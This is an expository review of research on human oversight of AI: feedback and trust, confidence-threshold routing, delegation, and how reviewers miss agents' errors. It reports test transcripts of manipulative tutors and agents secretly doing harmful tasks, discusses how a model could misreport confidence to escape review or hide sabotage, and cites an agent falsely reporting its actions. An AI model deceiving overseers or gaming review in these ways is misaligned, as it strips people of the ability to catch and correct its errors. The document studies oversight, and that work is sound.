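Overseers often lack the feedback that made learning possible in Li and Steyvers's experiment. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler kind of learning in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants discussed five reasoning questions with an AI adviser. On the earlier questions, the adviser argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the group.

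With feedback after each question, people followed consistently right advisers 67% of the time and consistently wrong ones 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the right advisers 38% of the time and the wrong ones 48% of the time. People who can't tell a consistently right adviser from a consistently wrong one are unlikely to notice when an adviser that claims 90% confidence is right only 75% of the time.

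Even feedback did not fully protect participants. In the first experiment, 61% of those whose adviser had been wrong four times in a row still accepted its answer to a fifth question that they had been unsure about. That adviser argued at length in conversation, which may be harder to discount than a number.

Jones and colleagues point out that people usually consult an AI about things they don't already know, which makes its errors hard to spot. The results of financial or career advice may take years to appear and may also depend on many other factors. Some historical and political questions never get a definite answer. People overseeing a long software project or a research report face similar problems, since an error may surface months later or not at all.

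An overseer who checks only low-confidence answers also rarely discovers errors in the ones she accepts. In Li and Steyvers's model, an answer that nobody checks produces no prediction error, so her trust in an overconfident AI doesn't change. To learn about its overconfidence, she would have to check some of its confident answers as well.

If an AI's confidence still distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones, it is safer for the developer to correct overconfidence or underconfidence before overseers see the AI's stated confidence. The developer still has to check a random sample of answers, including confident ones, for correctness, but each overseer no longer has to learn the correction alone.

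## Does confidence pick out the cases that a person should decide?

An overseer who checks every answer saves little time by using an AI, so organisations often divide the cases between the person and the AI. Either the AI hands over the cases it is unsure about, which relies on its confidence in its answers, or the person chooses which cases to delegate, which relies largely on her confidence in her own. In recent experiments, both arrangements missed most of the possible gain.

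### Threshold routing and its ceiling

In threshold routing, the system decides a case if its confidence reaches a set level and otherwise hands it to a person. The developer usually tries many levels on cases with known answers and chooses the one that gives the highest accuracy.

A handover changes the outcome in only two situations. It corrects an error if the AI is wrong and the person is right, and it introduces one if the AI is right and the person is wrong. So

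accuracy with routing = AI accuracy + share of cases corrected − share of cases spoiled.

The best possible router would give the person every case where she would correct the AI's error and none where she would replace a correct answer with a wrong one. However good the confidence signal is, the gain in accuracy over the AI alone cannot exceed the share of cases that the AI gets wrong and the person gets right.

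*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested this with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model was right on 68.9% of the test items, and a majority vote of people was right on 49.9%. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even a perfect choice between the two on every item would have reached only about 78%.

The same figures imply that the AI was right and people were wrong on about 28% of items. Handing items over to people would have spoiled three correct answers for every error it fixed, so handing over a random tenth of the items would have lowered accuracy by about two points. Choosing items by the AI's confidence would have avoided lowering accuracy only if it selected the items people would fix at more than three times the rate of those they would spoil.

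### A test on nine sources of questions

The study used 1,886 items from nine existing sources, covering factual questions, long stories, reasoning puzzles, expert-level science and detecting deceptive AI behaviour. GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times. The researchers took its most common answer and averaged the confidence it stated with that answer. More than 420 people recruited online also answered the items and rated their confidence, with at least three people per item.

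The researchers left one factual source out of the routing test because the AI got 98.3% of its items right, so routing could have added at most 1.7 points. They used 40% of the remaining 1,586 items to recalibrate the confidence ratings and set the thresholds, and tested both on the other 952. Some routing rules used only the AI's confidence. Others also required the person to be confident, or more confident than the AI, before her answer replaced the AI's.

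The best rules were right on 69.3% of the 952 items, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. Of the four additional right answers, three were on factual look-up questions and one was on graduate-level science. The researchers estimated that their study had only about a 5% chance of detecting a difference this small.

They attribute the small gain partly to the AI's confidence, which they say was distributed similarly for right and wrong answers. In their more detailed analysis, the best version of the AI's confidence had an AUROC2 of 0.81 on 191 items chosen because the AI was unsure of them, as high as the best model in Cacioli's comparison. But on 306 deception items, the AI's confidence was hardly better than chance, at about 0.51.

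The figure of 0.81 may also overstate how useful the confidence was for routing. The 191 items came from eight sources that varied widely in difficulty, so confidence could separate right answers from wrong ones partly by being lower on the harder sources. But the router had separate thresholds for different sources, so it needed confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones within each source.

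Errors that people and the AI share also limit what routing can gain. On the 122 low-confidence items in the test set, the AI was right 37.7% of the time and a majority vote of people was right 35.2% of the time. Perfect routing between them would have raised accuracy to 53.3%, but the threshold rules reached at most 41.8%. A routing system has to estimate whether the particular person is likely to be right, as well as whether the AI is likely to be wrong.

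### Giving people help with the unsure cases

The researchers also tried two ways of helping people with the low-confidence items. In the first, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. In the second, called subtask delegation, the AI split an item into smaller questions and answered them. A person also answered those on which the AI's confidence was below 0.8, and the AI then combined everything into a final answer.

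The table gives the accuracy of majority votes on the 122 test items, with the three deception sources combined:

| Type of item (number) | People alone | With the AI's top two answers | With subtask delegation | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual look-up (20) | 45% | 30% | 55% | 30% |
| Long stories (16) | 38% | 56% | 63% | 63% |
| Reasoning puzzles (46) | 28% | 24% | 26% | 26% |
| Graduate-level science (12) | 50% | 50% | 8% | 33% |
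| Humanity's Last Exam, very hard expert questions (11) | 0% | 18% | 18% | 0% |
| Deception detection (17) | 53% | 76% | 0% | 82% |
| All (122) | 35% | 39% | 30% | 38% |

Most of these groups are too small for firm conclusions about a single type of item. The effect of showing people the top two answers is clearer in individual people's accuracy, which rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. But the improvement came mainly from people adopting correct suggestions. Their accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% on items the AI got right, but only from 19.3% to 24.6% on items the AI got wrong, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. People adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Their answers had become more like the AI's, which helps little when a router sends them cases because the AI may be wrong.

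Subtask delegation worked best on factual questions that require combining several facts, where people answered almost half of the subtasks. It also worked well on the long stories, but the AI answered 99.5% of those subtasks, so we can learn little about people from that result. On some science questions, the AI was at least 90% confident in every subtask and still reached the wrong final answer.

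### Detecting deception

The deception items are questions about whether an AI assistant's behaviour in a transcript is suspicious. The transcripts come from three sources. In the first, a tutor tries to make the user do something unsafe, such as click on a suspicious link. In the second, an agent secretly carries out a harmful task alongside its assigned one. In the third, an assistant may argue for false answers.

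Subtask delegation gave the wrong answer on all 17 deception items in the table. GPT-5-mini had split up the topic of each conversation instead of the question about the assistant. It turned one transcript, in which a tutor tried to get the user to click on a malicious link, into ten subtasks about gardening. None was about whether the tutor was acting suspiciously, and few reached a person because the model was confident about most of them. Guessing "yes" or "no" would get about half of such items right, so a score of zero suggests a fault in the method rather than people's inability to spot deception. The researchers suggest instructing the model to write subtasks about the assistant's behaviour.

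On the full test set, people judged the tutors slightly more accurately than the AI did, getting 50 of 60 right compared with 49. People caught social manipulation, such as a tutor steering the conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the AI caught technical threats such as suspicious links. A router could send each kind of case to whichever is better at it, but it would first have to classify the threat.

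People and the AI disagreed on 60% of the transcripts of agents with a secret task. The researchers see this as a large opportunity to combine human and AI judgments, but on yes-or-no questions, even someone who guessed would appear to correct half of the AI's errors. People were right on 42% of these transcripts and the AI on 58%. About two thirds of the agents had completed the harmful task, so answering "suspicious" every time would have been more accurate than either.

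Stronger models than GPT-5-mini would leave people fewer errors to correct. People were right on about 29% of the items that GPT-5-mini got wrong. If that share stayed the same for a model that was right 95% of the time, perfect routing would raise accuracy by only 1.4 points. The participants in this study were lay people, and experts might correct a larger share. The outcome for deception is harder to predict, because the systems that deceive will improve along with those that look for it.

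### When people choose what to delegate

Earlier experiments suggested that people are bad at choosing which cases to delegate. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports that Fügener and colleagues (2022) linked inefficient delegation to people's over- or underconfidence in themselves, and that Taudien and colleagues (2024) found that people who were better at monitoring their own thinking delegated more appropriately.

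In both experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts delegated more effectively after seeing an explanation of the AI's general logic. In the first experiment, 149 German estate agents predicted the listing prices of four apartments and could delegate any of them to an AI without seeing its prediction. Half of the agents first saw charts of how features such as living space affected the AI's predictions. A prediction counted as right if it was within 10% of the listing price.

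| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of own predictions that agents expected to get right | 54% | 44% |
| Share they got right | 11% | 14% |
| Apartments delegated | 41% | 54% |
| Average error on apartments they kept | €477,712 | €289,856 |
| Average error on all apartments | €335,426 | €183,929 |

The explanations made the agents less overconfident, but not clearly better at predicting prices. They also seem to have helped agents choose which apartments to keep. For one of the four apartments, agents had to decide whether to delegate before seeing any details, and the explanations did not reduce their error when they kept that apartment. If the agents had only learned to price apartments better, their error should have fallen there too. That comparison relies on few decisions, so it isn't conclusive.

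Even with explanations, the agents would have done better to delegate every apartment to the AI, whose average error on its own was €113,524. Assigning each apartment to whichever of the two was more accurate would have reduced the error to €92,450. The agents could therefore have improved on the AI's predictions, but they kept too many apartments that they priced badly, even though on average they expected the AI to be right 16 percentage points more often than they would be.

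The first experiment measured calibration, not sensitivity. In the second, finance and insurance workers rated their confidence in predicting whether each of 30 borrowers had repaid a loan. Excluding inattentive participants reduced the sample from 200 to 152. Explanations raised the share of loans participants delegated from 53.5% to 59.1% and the accuracy of the final predictions from 63.2% to 66.0%.

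To test sensitivity, the researchers compared people's confidence on easy loans, which an earlier group had predicted correctly 80.5% of the time, and hard ones, which that group had predicted correctly 46.2% of the time. Confidence averaged 69.8% on the easy loans and 67.5% on the hard ones without explanations, and 66.2% and 61.0% with them. The gap grew from about two points to five, an improvement, but still small next to the 34-point gap in the earlier group's accuracy. The test measures whether people recognise loans that are hard for everyone, not whether they can tell which of their own predictions are wrong.

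### Beliefs about the AI

*Knowing (Not) to Know* treats delegation mainly as a response to people's confidence in themselves. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) found that beliefs about the AI matter too. In the study, 240 people checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about pictures, with ten trials of each task. On every trial, they either answered themselves or let a simulated AI answer, then learned the right answer. The AI was right on 30% of the grammar trials, 60% of the travel trials and 90% of the picture trials.

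A 10-point increase in people's estimate of the AI's accuracy raised their odds of delegating by about 21%, while the same increase in their confidence in themselves lowered those odds by about 14%. Biswas and colleagues call beliefs about the AI the main driver of delegation, but the difference between the two effects is within the margin of error.

People also carried their beliefs about the AI from one task to the next. If their estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, it was 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next, although the AI's accuracy in the two tasks was unrelated. Someone who had just seen the AI do well on pictures would therefore delegate too much of the grammar task at first.

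Feedback corrected such beliefs slowly. Biswas and colleagues compared each change in belief with the change required by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence. Suppose a person thinks the AI is right 60% of the time and gives that belief the same weight as nine observed answers. After one wrong answer, her estimate should fall six points (0.6 ÷ 10), to 54%. The participants changed their estimates by only about half as much as they should have. In this example, that would leave her at 57%.

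The experiment cannot show whether people delegated the right questions within a task, because they rated their confidence about the task in general. Each rating used to predict a decision was also given before the trial in which they made that decision.

### Reviewing the work of agents

AI agents carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing software or searching hospital records, and often leave the results for people to review. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied threshold routing to such tasks. They tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits, in which an agent read a patient's record, answered a question such as whether kidney injury followed a scan, and stated its confidence. For each system, they looked for the cheapest review policy that met a reliability target, then tested it on new cases.

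Two of the systems were almost equally accurate, GPT-5.4 at 72.8% and Sonnet 5 at 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 needed them to review 29.6%. Sonnet 5 would therefore need 96 fewer reviews per 1,000 audits, despite being slightly less accurate. But Chatrath and colleagues assumed how often reviewers would succeed instead of measuring it, so the actual amount of review needed could be higher or lower.

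People who review agents' work can miss many errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, an error that the automatic checks did not catch. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. For 34 of the 43 they left unfixed (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only 0.2 to 0.3 points higher when they had fixed the defect than when they had not. If they had referred the tasks they were unsure about to a manager, the manager would have received few of the faulty ones.

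Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 of those they made only general checks, such as repeating the supplied example. In 35 cases, they produced evidence that could reveal the defect, but in five of these they failed to recognise what it meant. For example, one program ignored refunds when adding up a customer's charges. A participant could expose this error by testing a charge followed by an equal refund and seeing that the balance was not zero.

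Ratings of how thoroughly people had checked were a better guide to whether they had fixed a defect than their confidence was. The ratings averaged 4.14 for defects that participants fixed and 3.49 for those they missed. Dissanayake and colleagues also found that participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the silent defect. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence that a visible failure briefly makes people more careful.

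Making an agent's work easier to inspect may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) compared two displays of a web-browsing agent's work. One showed the agent's steps and screenshots. The other added a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant steps. Twelve people judged whether the agent's answers were right, and half of the answers were wrong.

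With the new display, people took an average of 230 seconds to identify a wrong answer instead of 271. Their accuracy was 77% compared with 73%, a difference of two judgements out of 48. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6. This may be because the display put a green tick beside each requirement the agent reported meeting, even if the report was false.

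These experiments are small, and the researchers chose tasks or planted errors so there would be something to find. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that much oversight research uses artificial checking tasks like these. In ordinary work, errors may be rarer, and reviewers may have less reason to look for them.

### Errors that confidence cannot flag

Threshold routing never sends a person the errors that the AI makes with high confidence. If confidence has an AUROC2 of 0.5, as it nearly did on the deception items, handing over the least confident fifth of cases catches only about a fifth of the errors, as random selection would, and recalibration cannot fix this.

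A system with a good overall AUROC2 can still make confident errors. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases and makes 50 errors. It reports 90% confidence in its 950 right answers, 50% in 40 of the errors and 99% in the other ten. Its AUROC2 is 0.80. If it hands cases below 70% confidence to a person, the person sees the 40 errors but not the other ten. Only a threshold above 99% would catch those ten, and it would hand over every case. If those ten errors are the most harmful, the system can look well monitored even though nobody reviews the cases that most need it.

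Random checks can find errors of this kind, but they take a lot of work. Even reviewers who recognised every error they saw would have to check about 250 of the 960 answers the system kept to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten errors. If they caught errors only as often as the participants in the coding experiment did, they would have to check about two thirds of the 960.

Confidence is also a poor signal if the system misreports it. A model may state high confidence even when it has information suggesting that its answer is wrong. If training rewarded a system for finishing tasks without review, it could learn to report confidence high enough to avoid review. A system trying to hide sabotage would have the same reason to do so. Accurate confidence reports on ordinary test questions would not rule this out, because the system could misreport its confidence only where a review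 would expose a problem.

None of these studies tested a model that deliberately misreported its confidence. The closest evidence is an agent's false report of its actions in an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. The agent was ordering food and reported that it had added three items to the basket. The participant believed the report, but the basket held only two.

Comparing stated confidence with token probabilities might expose some misreporting. But the two often disagree even when nobody suspects deception, so a mismatch alone is weak evidence. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* suggests training probes on a model's internal activations to detect when it is confidently wrong, but does not test this approach.

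*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch agents' errors and that people need to supervise agents while they work. Live supervision takes more time, and it can also fail if the supervisor sees only the agent's account of its work. In the food order, for example, a person could have seen the mistake by looking at the basket itself.
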